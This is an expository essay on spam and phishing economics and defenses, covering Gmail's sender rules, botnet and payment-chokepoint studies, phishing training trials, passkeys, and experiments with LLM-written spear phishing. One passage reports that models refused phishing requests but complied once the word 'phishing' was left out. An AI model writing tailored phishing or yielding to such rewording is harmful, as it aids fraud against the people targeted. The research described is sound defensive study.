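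A large provider can also impose conditions on senders, because few businesses can do without their customers on Gmail. Google began in 2022 by requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail addresses. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75 percent. Kumaran, who manages Gmail's security products, also announced stricter rules for 2024, which Yahoo adopted too. They apply to bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses.

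Bulk senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, while Google accepts either SPF or DKIM from everyone else. Bulk senders must also let people unsubscribe from commercial mail with one click, act on the request within two days, and keep their spam complaint rate below a limit, which EmailCloud's *Gmail and Yahoo Require Authentication for Bulk Senders* gives as 0.3 percent. Spammers can authenticate their mail as easily as anyone else, but they will find it harder to email a million strangers and keep complaints under 3,000.

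Gmail enforced the rules gradually. It started rejecting some noncompliant mail in April 2024 and then raised the share, according to a help page from Organizer. By January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* (2026), it was permanently rejecting such mail from bulk senders, so the messages did not even reach the spam folder.

In October 2024, Google reported that its users were receiving 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024, according to tech360.tv. If both figures cover the same period, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. Google also found that 50 percent more bulk senders were following its recommended security practices. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains added authentication or DMARC records in the first 60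 days of the year. Valimail sells authentication services, but its count is consistent with Google's findings.

These figures show that senders complied with the rules, but not that they sent less spam. In Kaspersky's worldwide count, spam's share of mail fell by only 2.28 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, to about 45 percent, and it rose again late in 2025. The rules mostly make mail easier to sort and do little to stop people from sending spam.

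Google's stated blocking rate has also hardly changed. In 2023 Kumaran said that Gmail blocked more than 99.9 percent of unwanted messages, or nearly 15 billion a day. Google gives the same percentage today, and the volume it reports comes to about 14.4 billion a day. At that rate Gmail would let through at most about two unwanted messages a year for each of its 2.5 billion users. But this calculation depends on what Google counts as spam, and Google can't count a bad message that neither its filters nor its users recognize.

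The defense still seemed to be improving in 2024, based on Wen's figures. A new language model trained on phishing, malware and spam blocked 20 percent more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times as many user reports a day. Gmail users reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. Wen credits the new protections, but changes in what scammers sent or how often people reported it could also have affected that number.

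### Honest senders who get blocked

Small senders have had more trouble with these defenses. Mail from OutVoice, a company with four employees, went to spam folders, sometimes with a phishing alert attached, according to IBM. Its employees did not know where to get help, and one of them, Diao, knew of no option except "filling out a Google form and literally just screaming into the void." In a survey by Mailgun, which sells email services, 63 percent of senders were at least somewhat familiar with the 2024 rules, and those who sent the most mail knew them best.

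To help senders fix problems, Google publishes instructions for setting up authentication, and its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists error codes that identify which check a message failed. One code covers a server whose IP address has no matching entry in the internet's directory. Gmail slows mail from such a server until its owner fixes this. A company with technical staff can follow these instructions, but someone who runs a mail server for a small club may not know that the entry exists.

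A small sender can pay a mail service to handle all this, but may then share an IP address with strangers. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* warns that sharing an address or domain can hurt delivery for everyone who uses it. If the small sender runs its own server instead, it sends too little mail to build much of a record. Large senders have it easier either way, so the defense that hinders spammers also pushes honest people toward large mail companies.

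Large providers also make large-scale mistakes. In January 2026, customers of the email company Loops found that Gmail was sending their messages to spam with an alarming banner. Kaczmarek (2026), in *Gmail doesn’t like YouTube*, traced the problem to shortened links to YouTube, which Google also owns. Later that month, Google (2026) reported that Gmail had spent 4 hours and 53 minutes checking fewer messages for spam, and had put warnings on some of the messages it did not check. TechRepublic reported that promotional mail flooded into people's main inboxes while messages from trusted senders carried security warnings.

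### The dispute over political fundraising

Email filtering has become a partisan issue in the United States. Researchers at North Carolina State University examined campaign mail from before the 2020 election and found that Gmail's filter favored the left while Outlook's and Yahoo's favored the right, according to Campaigns & Elections' *What Potential Tech Biases Mean for Political Email Senders*. EmailTooltester puts the gaps between left and right at 59.3 percent for Gmail, 20.4 percent for Outlook and 14.2 percent for Yahoo. The filters adjusted somewhat when users moved messages in or out of the spam folder, Gmail's most of all, but this did not necessarily remove the bias.

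Three Republican committees, the RNC, NRSC and NRCC, cited the study in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President* (2022), which argued that Google's filtering amounted to an illegal contribution to Democrats. The commission dismissed the complaint, and a federal court dismissed a lawsuit by the Republican National Committee. The judge called the committee's claims "pure speculation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026).

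In 2025 the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory sent pairs of emails that were identical except for the donation link. One linked to WinRed, which collects donations for Republicans, and the other to ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. The firm told the conservative site Townhall that Gmail delivered the ActBlue version but put the WinRed version in the spam folder with a warning. That August Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned Google's parent company in a letter that filters which keep people from receiving political mail they expect may break the law against unfair or deceptive practices. Google said in a statement quoted by Townhall (2026) that its filters use signals such as users' spam reports and apply equally to all senders, whatever their politics.

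Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reported another explanation. Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that monitors accounts set up to catch spam, found that WinRed's messages reached those accounts far more often than ActBlue's. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who runs the blocklist SURBL, saw the same pattern and suspected that the senders had bought lists of addresses. He said that SURBL applied the same standard to political messages and advertisements.

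Dijkxhoorn's account would also explain Targeted Victory's result. The firm kept the same wording but changed the link's domain, so a filter that relied on domain reputation would have treated the two versions differently even if it didn't consider party. But many Republican campaigns share WinRed's domain, so a campaign that emailed only people who had signed up could have had its mail filtered because others emailed people who hadn't.

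Google had been using SURBL's data in Gmail and stopped by mid-September 2025. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) describes an attempt by researchers Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell to estimate the donations lost to spam filtering. From June 30 to September 15, first-time donations through WinRed were 75 percent below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, which bias at Google alone would not explain. Counting an earlier drop at Outlook, the researchers estimated that Republicans missed 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million. That is about $820 each, which seems high for a first donation by email, so the total depends heavily on how they valued each one.

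The Washington Examiner opinion article *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* accepts that the filters may have been reacting to senders' behavior, but objects that a few companies have unaccountable power over political communication. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, sees more danger in a government agency policing those companies' decisions, and says the First Amendment forbids it.

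Google made a concession to political campaigns in August 2026. *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that political committees can become verified senders if they are registered with an election authority and pass identity and background checks. No more than 0.3 percent of their messages over 14 days may draw spam complaints. The title's "bypass" may be too strong, since Mailgun points out that Google has not said exactly how it treats verified mail, only that senders who lose their status go back to ordinary filtering.

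Google says the program connects people with mail they want and leaves them in control of their inboxes. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, called it a "VIP lane for campaigns" and expected a flood of unwanted appeals. Some Democrats also worry about scam PACs, political committees that spend little of the money they raise on campaigns. Such a committee could pass the identity check because it is registered, and donors who don't know where their money goes have no reason to mark its mail as spam.

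## The business of spam, since 2008

Filters and sender checks stop messages, but they leave alone the reason for sending them, which is usually money. A spammer who advertises pills is running a business, and its profit is

profit = *N* × *d* × *b* × *m* − *C*

Here *N* is the number of messages the spammer sends, *d* the share that reaches an inbox, *b* the share of those that leads to a sale, *m* the margin on each sale and *C* the total cost. Sending costs so little that a spammer can make up for a tiny *d* and *b* with an enormous *N*. Until 2008 nobody outside the business had measured well how many people buy from spam, and some guesses were very high. IBM's Joshua Corman estimated that spam from a single botnet, Storm, brought in millions of dollars a day.

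### Twenty-eight customers

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured the response to spam from inside the Storm botnet. Storm's operators sent their orders through a layer of infected computers, called proxies, to the computers that did the mailing. Storm's software turned any infected computer that was reachable from the internet into a proxy, so the researchers infected eight machines of their own. As orders passed through these machines, the researchers replaced the links in the spam with links to their own copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy recorded which visitors reached the purchase page but took no payment details. The researchers argued that this did no extra harm, because Storm would have sent the same people the same spam anyway.

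Over 26 days, the computers connected to these proxies received instructions to send about 348 million pharmacy messages. Excluding automatic visits by security software, the site had about 10,500 visitors, or one for every 33,000 messages. Of these, 28 tried to buy something, and all but one wanted a male-enhancement product. Their attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million messages.

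Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5 percent of Storm, so the whole pharmacy campaign may have brought in about $7,000 a day. If every day had matched its active days, it would have brought in roughly $3.5 million a year. These estimates could be well off because they rest on only 28 sales from one campaign, and the researchers warned against applying them to spam in general.

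Online pharmacies usually paid spammers only a commission on each sale. If that was half, the spammer earned about $4 per million messages, while renting a botnet cost roughly $80 per million. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam themselves. They also found that it went to much the same mix of email domains as the messages that spread Storm to new computers, which only the owners had reason to send. If the margin was that thin, a modest new defense could eliminate the profit.

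### What a better filter does to profit

The researchers could not tell how many of the messages reached an inbox overall, so they measured *d* and *b* only in combination, as one sale per 12.4 million messages. Income is still proportional to *d*. If a filter that catches 99 percent of spam is improved to catch 99.9 percent, the share that gets through falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the spammer's income falls from $4 per million messages to 40 cents.

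If a better filter cuts a spammer's income per message to a tenth, whether the spammer stays in business depends on the costs. Suppose a million messages cost $2 to send and used to bring in $4. The old profit of $2 becomes a loss of $1.60, and sending more adds to the loss. But if most of the costs are fixed, the spammer can send ten times as many messages and recover the old income. Kanich and colleagues guessed that the Storm botnet's main expense was the wages of two or three good programmers, which don't rise with the number of messages. A better filter can therefore lead to more spam, at least until the spammer runs out of hijacked computers or addresses.

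The arithmetic changes when messages are few and each success is worth a lot. The second column below shows a made-up fraud in which a criminal spends $1 each on 1,000 fake invoices that appear to come from a company's real suppliers. One in ten gets past the filter, and one in 100 of those persuades somebody to pay $50,000.

| | 1 million pharmacy messages | 1,000 false invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $4 | $50,000 |
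| Cost | $2 | $1,000 |
| Profit | $2 | $49,000 |
| Average profit if a tenth as many get through | −$1.60 | $4,000 |

The same improvement in the filter cuts income by 90 percent in both cases, but the invoice fraud still makes money. The filter would have to stop more than 99.8 percent of the false invoices to make it unprofitable, and it would have far less to learn from because each message is different. AI makes tailoring cheaper, so more fraud will be of the kind in the second column.

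### The McColo shutdown

Another way to reduce the spammer's profit is to raise *C*. A large test of this came in November 2008, when the two networks that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, rented servers to customers who used them to control botnets, and complaints to the company had achieved nothing. Brian Krebs, then a reporter at The Washington Post, had spent four months collecting evidence from security firms and showed it to both networks before they acted.

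The operators of six major botnets could no longer send orders to the computers they had infected. Claburn (2008), in *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo*, reported an average of 11.9 spam messages per second over the next day, down 60 percent from 30.1 the month before. Other estimates of the drop ranged from half to three quarters.

The drop in spam did not last, because the hijacked computers were still infected and their operators needed only a new place from which to control them. On November 15 McColo got back online through another carrier for a few hours, and Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, saw the botnets of McColo's customers start sending spam again. By February, *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* (Hines, 2009) concluded that attacking spam at its source can work, but apparently not for long.

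Some users also noticed less of a change than the totals suggest. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The spam caught by the provider's blocklists fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. Another check, which rejected mail to nonexistent addresses, had stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days before the shutdown and stopped about 50,000 afterwards. The shutdown had removed a lot of spam that simple checks were already catching, so a provider that relied only on blocklists would have seen a smaller improvement than one that also filtered by content.

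### Three banks

Spammers could replace McColo because many companies rent out servers. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for something harder to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites and placed more than 100 orders for pills, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

A single spam sale could involve many businesses. In one case, a botnet called Grum delivered an advertisement for Viagra with a link to a store named Pharmacy Express. The store's domain came from a Russian registrar, and its entry in the internet's directory was on a server in China. The website was hosted in Brazil and the payment page in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. The pills arrived from Chennai, India, ten days later. The spammer handled only the advertising, for a commission, while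 an organization known as an affiliate program ran the store and arranged payment and delivery.

A defender could try to break this chain at any point, but most of the links were cheap to replace. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had sold almost 40 percent of the advertised domains, but if it had suspended them, the stores could have bought new ones elsewhere for less than a dollar each. Virtual servers whose owners ignored complaints cost as little as $30 a month.

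Banks were much scarcer. The 76 orders for which the researchers obtained payment records went through only 13 banks. Three of these, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St. Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for the stores advertised in over 95 percent of the spam for these goods. Their share of actual sales could be different.

A store needs a bank to collect card payments for it. If customers dispute their charges and the store has disappeared, the bank has to cover the refunds, so few banks will knowingly accept a store that is likely to disappear. Opening an account takes days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for four months after the study. Many stores changed banks during that time, but the researchers found only one new bank.

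They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain online payments to the banks that served these stores. A few test purchases would be enough to keep the list of banks current, and the issuers could update it faster than a store could open a new account. But they expected political difficulties, and it was not clear that the sales were illegal in the countries where the banks were based. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) added that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

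### Cutting off the payments

Trademark owners and card networks soon tried a version of this idea. Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeits in June 2011, and that November some brand owners began filing complaints against individual stores. An investigator bought something from a store, and the card records showed which bank had taken the money. The brand owner then complained to the card network, which could fine the bank if it kept the store as a client.

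In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tried to order 676 times from 40 affiliate programs over two years and succeeded 429 times. They also obtained data on about 170 complaints. Accounts that attracted a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a program that had lost an account, with the number of lost accounts in brackets.

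| Next purchase | Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints drove pharmacies to other banks but did not make them more likely to stop selling. Moving was still expensive, and one pharmacy advertiser wrote on a forum that "Visa is burning us with napalm." Banks commonly held back 10 percent of such a store's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds, and a store that lost its account could lose all of that money, in many cases more than $1 million.

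Software sellers did worse. The table covers only 16 of their accounts, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. One large software maker had pursued every program that sold its products and complained about each new account, so any bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately. One program, OEMPay, told its advertisers in November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for another way to take payments. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for pirated software. McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing accounts here and there raises costs, but that putting sellers out of business requires pursuing all of them relentlessly.

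Two programs that sold software survived by removing the complaining company's products and continuing to sell other companies' products. Only a brand's owner could file a complaint, and no other owner did. Some pharmacies likewise switched from Viagra to its generic equivalent, though American customers might not recognize the name sildenafil citrate. Others disguised their transactions. In 2010 close to 90 percent of pharmacy payments carried the correct code for the type of business, but by 2012 nearly 70 percent carried a code for something else, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller ran its payments through a car rental agency in Spain.

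The stores also tried to filter out investigators before charging their cards. Some telephoned new customers or asked for a scan of a driver's license, and many genuine customers gave up. An advertiser for a program that had begun to require photo identification said that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. Programs that tried PayPal or Bitcoin instead of cards had little success, according to McCoy and colleagues. That was in 2012, and the method depends on customers having no other convenient way to pay.

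Payment pressure has also worked outside spam. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that it hampered services that charge a fee to flood a website with traffic, and made it riskier for them to accept payments.

### The cost of keeping up

Spam can be expensive even when defenders are not losing to it. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, so society lost about $100 for every dollar they received. The true ratio is probably higher, because the estimate compares American losses with worldwide revenue. An earlier draft (Reiley and Rao, 2012) gave the same ratio per dollar of profit, which is a weaker claim because profit is smaller than revenue.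 That draft put the ratio for spam at three times the ratio for car theft.

These costs continue even if the amount of spam in inboxes stays level for years. Every year, providers pay for engineers and for servers that receive and discard spam, and users spend time deleting what gets through. Spammers have no reason to stop as long as they cover their own much smaller costs. Rao and Reiley also noted that the $20 billion cost would have been much higher without companies' investment in anti-spam technology.

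They favored adding economic measures to the technical ones. *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million* quotes their recommendation of legal action at choke points such as payment processing. They thought that raising merchants' costs could make many campaigns unprofitable at the going rate of $20 to $50 per million messages. That rate was several times what Storm's pharmacy spam had earned per million messages, so a spammer who paid it had to earn more per message than Storm did to break even.

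### Why senders still don't pay

Charging for email looks like an even more direct solution. Bill Gates suggested postage of perhaps a penny or less per message, which an ordinary person would hardly notice. At a penny each, a million messages would cost $10,000, more than 1,200 times the revenue from a million messages sent through Storm. Even at a thousandth of a cent per message, postage would have exceeded the pharmacy's entire revenue.

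Postage would also discourage some mail that people want, such as a club's newsletter. Loder's *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* therefore proposes an attention bond, a deposit that an unknown sender has to risk to make first contact. The recipient sets the amount, keeps the money if the message is a nuisance and returns it if the message is welcome. An honest sender who chooses recipients carefully pays almost nothing. A spammer with Storm's results who risked one cent per message could lose up to $124,000 for each $100 sale. Philip Raymond of Vanquish had already applied for a patent on the idea in 2002, according to *Attention Bonds* (2008), a post on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice.

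Another proposal replaced money with computing time. The sender's computer would have to solve a small puzzle for each message, which would take a moment for a single email but slow a mass mailing. Microsoft built such puzzles into Outlook 2007, the first large-scale deployment.

None of these schemes became a normal part of email. Charging works only if most providers require it, and a provider that goes first mainly blocks mail to its own users from senders who haven't signed up. Botnets are also a problem, because spammers can make other people's computers solve the puzzles and perhaps spend their owners' postage. Rao and Reiley warned that proposals to fix spam may overlook spammers' ability to adapt in ways like these.

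Charges have worked better where one company could impose them without other providers' agreement. Hotmail, for example, had surprising success with economic measures against people who sent spam from its own accounts. Gmail's later limit on complaints also works somewhat like a deposit, except that senders risk their reputation instead of money.

### What an attacker cannot do without

The history of pill spam suggests that defenders should look for things an attacker needs that someone else can take away. If the attacker needs volume, better filters and small charges per message can remove the profit. If the attacker needs victims to pay, investigators can trace the payments. If the attacker relies on a scarce supplier, as pill spammers did with the three banks, pressure on that supplier can do more than closing many websites.

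Pill spammers depended on all of these. The invoice fraudster in the example above does not need volume but still has to receive the $50,000. A bank that delays the transfer or a clerk who calls the supplier can therefore stop the fraud even after every filter has failed.

Political persuaders may need no payment from the people they target. MIT's *The economics of spam*, a set of lecture notes, makes a similar point about ideological attackers, who are hard to deter by making attacks less profitable because money is not their main aim. Campaigns that ask for donations do depend on a payment processor. But if a group only wants people to change their vote or stay home on election day, a government or a rich donor can cover its costs indefinitely. Such a group may still need many social network accounts or access to an AI model, and defenders can cut these off only if the group can't easily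 get them elsewhere.

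## Phishing and payment fraud up to 2026

Phishing travels through the same mail servers as pill spam, but the methods that contained spam work less well against it. A phisher may send only a handful of messages in the style of ordinary office mail, which gives a filter little to learn from, and one success can bring in enough money to cover many failures. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that spear phishing, in which the sender tailors each message to its recipient, makes up 0.1 percent of phishing mail but is linked to 66 percent of data breaches. The estimate comes from Barracuda Networks, which sells protection against such attacks.

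Even a very good filter lets through enough mail to cause trouble. UC San Diego Health, a hospital system with about 23,000 employees, receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them at its gateway. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) estimates that with a 99.9 percent success rate, roughly 15,000 potentially malicious messages could still slip through. That is less than one per employee per month, too few for a spammer selling pills to make a profit, but a thief who wants to get into the hospital's network may need only one to work.

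### The first day of a campaign

Phishers also work fast. A typical campaign sends people to a fake copy of a company's website, where they type in their passwords. Browsers compare each address a user opens with a list of known phishing sites and show a warning if there is a match, but a site can't go on the list until somebody finds it.

In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how long that takes, working with a large financial company that phishers often imitate. Many phishing sites load a logo or other material from the real company's servers, or send victims on to the real site afterwards. The company's logs record these requests, and if the visitor has used the real site before, the company can often tell whose account is at risk. The researchers matched a year of such requests, from October 2018 to September 2019, with lists of phishing sites, emails that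 customers had forwarded, and later fraud. The table shows the average course of an attack.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 h 42 min before detection | First visitor who is not a victim, probably the attacker testing the site |
| 8 h 44 min before detection | First victim |
| Detection | The site's address appears on a list of phishing sites |
| 1 hour after | Browser warnings have cut the attack's success rate to about 72% of its earlier level |
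| 2 hours after | About 44% |
| 7 hours after | Under 10% |
| 12 h 26 min after | Last victim |

About 63 percent of the victims had visited the phishing site before anyone detected it. Even if every browser had shown a warning from the minute of detection and every user had obeyed it, most of the victims would still have lost their passwords.

Phishers lengthen their head start by hiding their sites. Most of the sites use cloaking, which shows a harmless page or an error message to visitors that look like a security company's software. Phishers also hide the final address. Fewer than 4 percent of the emails that the researchers could trace linked directly to the page that stole the password, and the rest led there through another address. Attacks also vary widely around the average. Most phishing sites are small and short-lived, and a few skilled groups do most of the damage. The largest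 tenth of attacks accounted for 89 percent of victims, and one campaign ran for 259 days on a domain that its operators had taken over from someone else.

Phishers usually steal a victim's password some time before they take any money. At least 7.42 percent of the visitors whom the company could identify later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average about five days after their visit, though the fastest thefts took less than an hour. Because the company knew which customers had visited a phishing site, it could use this delay to secure their accounts before anyone misused them, and it did so for tens of thousands of people. But the method covered only about 39 percent of the known phishing sites aimed at the company, and a phisher who copies the logo to his own server leaves no trace in the company's logs. The data are also seven years old and concern a single brand.

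### Fraud without a false website

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier and requests a payment by email. A typical message says that a supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number for the next invoice. It needs no link or attachment, so a blocklist of websites doesn't help. If the fraudster has broken into the supplier's real mailbox, the message also passes every check on the sender's domain and can continue a real email thread about a real invoice.

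Americans reported losing $3 billion to business email compromise in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Most of that money was sent by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop. Only investment fraud caused larger losses, at $8.6 billion. Reported losses from all internet crime rose 26 percent in a year, to $20.9 billion, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI: Cybercrime Losses Neared $21 Billion in 2025*. These figures include only losses that victims reported, and they don't measure how much fraud defenders prevented.

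Phishing accounted for nearly a fifth of about a million complaints, more than any other crime, yet it is not among the FBI's ten costliest crimes, probably in part because it is often only the first step. When a thief steals a bookkeeper's password and uses the mailbox to redirect a payment, the victim will probably report the payment fraud rather than the phishing.

### Training the staff

Because filters miss some phishing emails, many employers teach their staff to recognize them. In a common type of drill, the employer sends a harmless imitation of a phishing email, and anyone who clicks its link lands on a page that explains the mistake. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an unusually careful trial of such drills at UC San Diego Health.

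The trial covered 19,789 employees and eight monthly drills in 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned people to five groups of about 3,950. Those who clicked in the control group saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups got either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, each in a general version or one about the email they had fallen for. The drills used ten emails, sent in varying order so that a low click rate on an easy-to-spot email late in the trial would not look like the result of training. The hospital system set its filters to let the emails through, so the trial measured only people's judgment.

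Averaged over the ten emails, just under 14 percent of the control group clicked, compared with about 12 percent of the trained groups, a statistically significant difference of 1.7 percentage points. A difference that small would barely hinder an attacker. If a phisher emails 20 employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95 percent at the control group's rate and about 92 percent at the trained groups' rate.

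The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2 percent of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31 percent clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. The clicks were also spread too widely for the hospital system to single out a small group of gullible employees for help. About 10 percent clicked in the first month, but by the eighth month 56 percent had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided seven emails in a row.

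The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the lesson. More than half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19 percent less likely to click on later emails than those who received one but did not finish it. That could mean the exercise works, or that careful people are more likely to finish exercises. Ho and colleagues lean somewhat toward the first explanation, because people who finished the plain page of advice showed no such improvement. The yearly security course required of all employees made no detectable difference either. People who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue to retake it.

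Earlier studies had mostly found larger benefits from training, but many tested volunteers in a laboratory, who spent several minutes on the material. Ho and colleagues point to another large trial, by Lain and others, which followed 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found no benefit and some sign of harm. In a later experiment by Lain's group, emails that only warned people of consequences for failing again worked as well as the lessons, so any benefit from training may come from the reminder.

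All of these trials measured clicks, and someone who clicks may still notice that the site is fake before typing a password. But a defense that requires every employee to be careful every time will fail in any large organization.

### Security keys and passkeys

The alternative is to give people a login that they can't hand over to a false site. A security key is a small device that people plug into a computer or tap against a phone. A passkey does the same job in software, on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager. Both use a pair of mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. The private key can sign data, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature but can't produce one.

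When a customer sets up a passkey at bank.example, the customer's device creates a new pair of keys for that domain. It keeps the private key and gives the bank the public one. A later login then works as follows:

1. The bank's website sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The browser passes the number to the device, together with the domain of the page that is asking. It takes the domain from the actual connection, so a copied logo makes no difference.
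3. The device looks for a key that belongs to this domain. If it has one, the customer approves the login with a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN, and the device signs the number along with information that identifies the site.
4. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

Suppose a phishing email leads the customer to bank-login.example. Even if the page convinces the customer, the device has no key for that domain and signs nothing. The phisher could get a fresh random number from the real bank and pass it to the victim's browser, but the browser will not let a page on one domain use a key that belongs to another. If a signature made for the false site did reach the bank, the bank would reject it because it would identify the wrong site.

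A code sent by text message lacks this protection because the customer can type it into any page. Oest and colleagues note that some phishing kits, the ready-made packages criminals use to build fake sites, can intercept such codes in real time. The phisher then enters the code at the real bank before it expires.

Passkeys, unlike filters and training, should not get weaker as phishing messages get better, because the software compares the site's domain with the right one at every login, regardless of what the email says. A well-trained employee makes the same comparison, but has to remember to do it on a busy day, when the email gives a good reason to hurry.

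Passkeys have gaps. Many websites that accept them still accept a password and a text message from someone who claims to have lost a device, and the phisher can ask the victim for those instead. Malicious software on the victim's computer can wait until the user logs in, then steal the file that keeps them logged in. A passkey also protects only the login, so it can't stop a bookkeeper from logging in to the company's real bank and paying a false invoice.

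### What AI changed for the attacker

Until recently, spear phishing was expensive because a person had to look up each target and write each message. The preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested whether language models could do this work. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), about 14 months later.

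The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who thought they had joined a study of targeted marketing emails. For half of them, an automated tool searched the web, built a profile and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a personal message. Of the people who received these emails without any human editing, 54 percent clicked the link. The click rate was also 54 percent for emails written by human experts, compared with 56 percent for AI emails that a person could correct and 12 percent for the ordinary spam sent to the control group.

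These figures became well known, but each group had only about 25 people. The control email was real spam that the researchers had toned down until mail programs accepted it, so the gap between 12 and 54 percent reflects the difference between crude and careful phishing more than anything specific to AI. Participants had also told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made them easier to find. A formatting error changed how the link looked in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and people clicked on 72 percent of those, compared with roughly 38 percent of the other 13. The AI may therefore have done better than the experts, or the difference may be chance.

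In a much larger test in 2026, Czybik and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of its regular security training. Starting with only a person's email address, their software searched for the address, read the first five results, wrote a profile, picked a suitable invented sender, such as a conference organizer, and composed the email. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote personal emails to 100 people, with five minutes to research each target and two minutes to write.

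| Email | Number sent | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by a human | 100 | 24.2% |
| Personal, written by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a human | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization nearly triples the click rate. That probably overstates its effect, because everyone who got a personalized email had some public information online, while most of those who got a generic one had none. About 600 of the people who got generic emails did have public information, and they clicked more often than the others, at about 7 percent for the AI's version and 5 percent for the human's. The click rate for personalized emails was perhaps one and a half to two times as high as theirs.

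More information about the target did not help the AI. People with the longest profiles clicked on about 6 percent of the personal emails, half as often as people with shorter profiles. The models tended to paraphrase a long profile until little of it was recognizable in the email, but with a short profile they used the few facts they had. People with long profiles also clicked somewhat less on the AI's generic email, so they may be more careful in general.

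The AI did much worse in Braunschweig than in the earlier study for several reasons. The employees had been trained and knew that a phishing exercise was coming. The researchers also used small open models that run on a single graphics card, because they assumed that a criminal would avoid online services that might notice him. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles. The AI had considerable room to improve, since a human achieved 24 percent in seven minutes per target, and the models on sale at the end of 2026 are far stronger than those used in either study.

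Cost matters more than the click rate. The Braunschweig emails cost about 3 cents each, so a click cost the attacker around 30 cents. The human writer was more convincing but needed about half an hour of work per click. At $30,000 per million messages, AI personalization is still hundreds of times more expensive than the botnets that sent pill spam. That is too expensive for selling pills but cheap for stealing passwords or redirecting payments. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

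The companies that build the models can do little about phishing on their own. In tests for the 2024 preprint, most models refused to write a phishing email but complied when the request left out the word "phishing". That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that limits on the model cannot separate phishing from honest mail.

### How much malicious mail AI writes

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda estimated how much malicious email AI writes, using hundreds of thousands of messages that Barracuda had detected. Nobody can be certain whether a person or a program wrote a given email, so the researchers measured how often their detection software mistakes human writing for AI. They did this by testing it on emails from before ChatGPT's release, nearly all of which people must have written. By their most cautious estimate, AI wrote at least 51 percent of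 spam by April 2025, but only about 14 percent of business email compromise messages.

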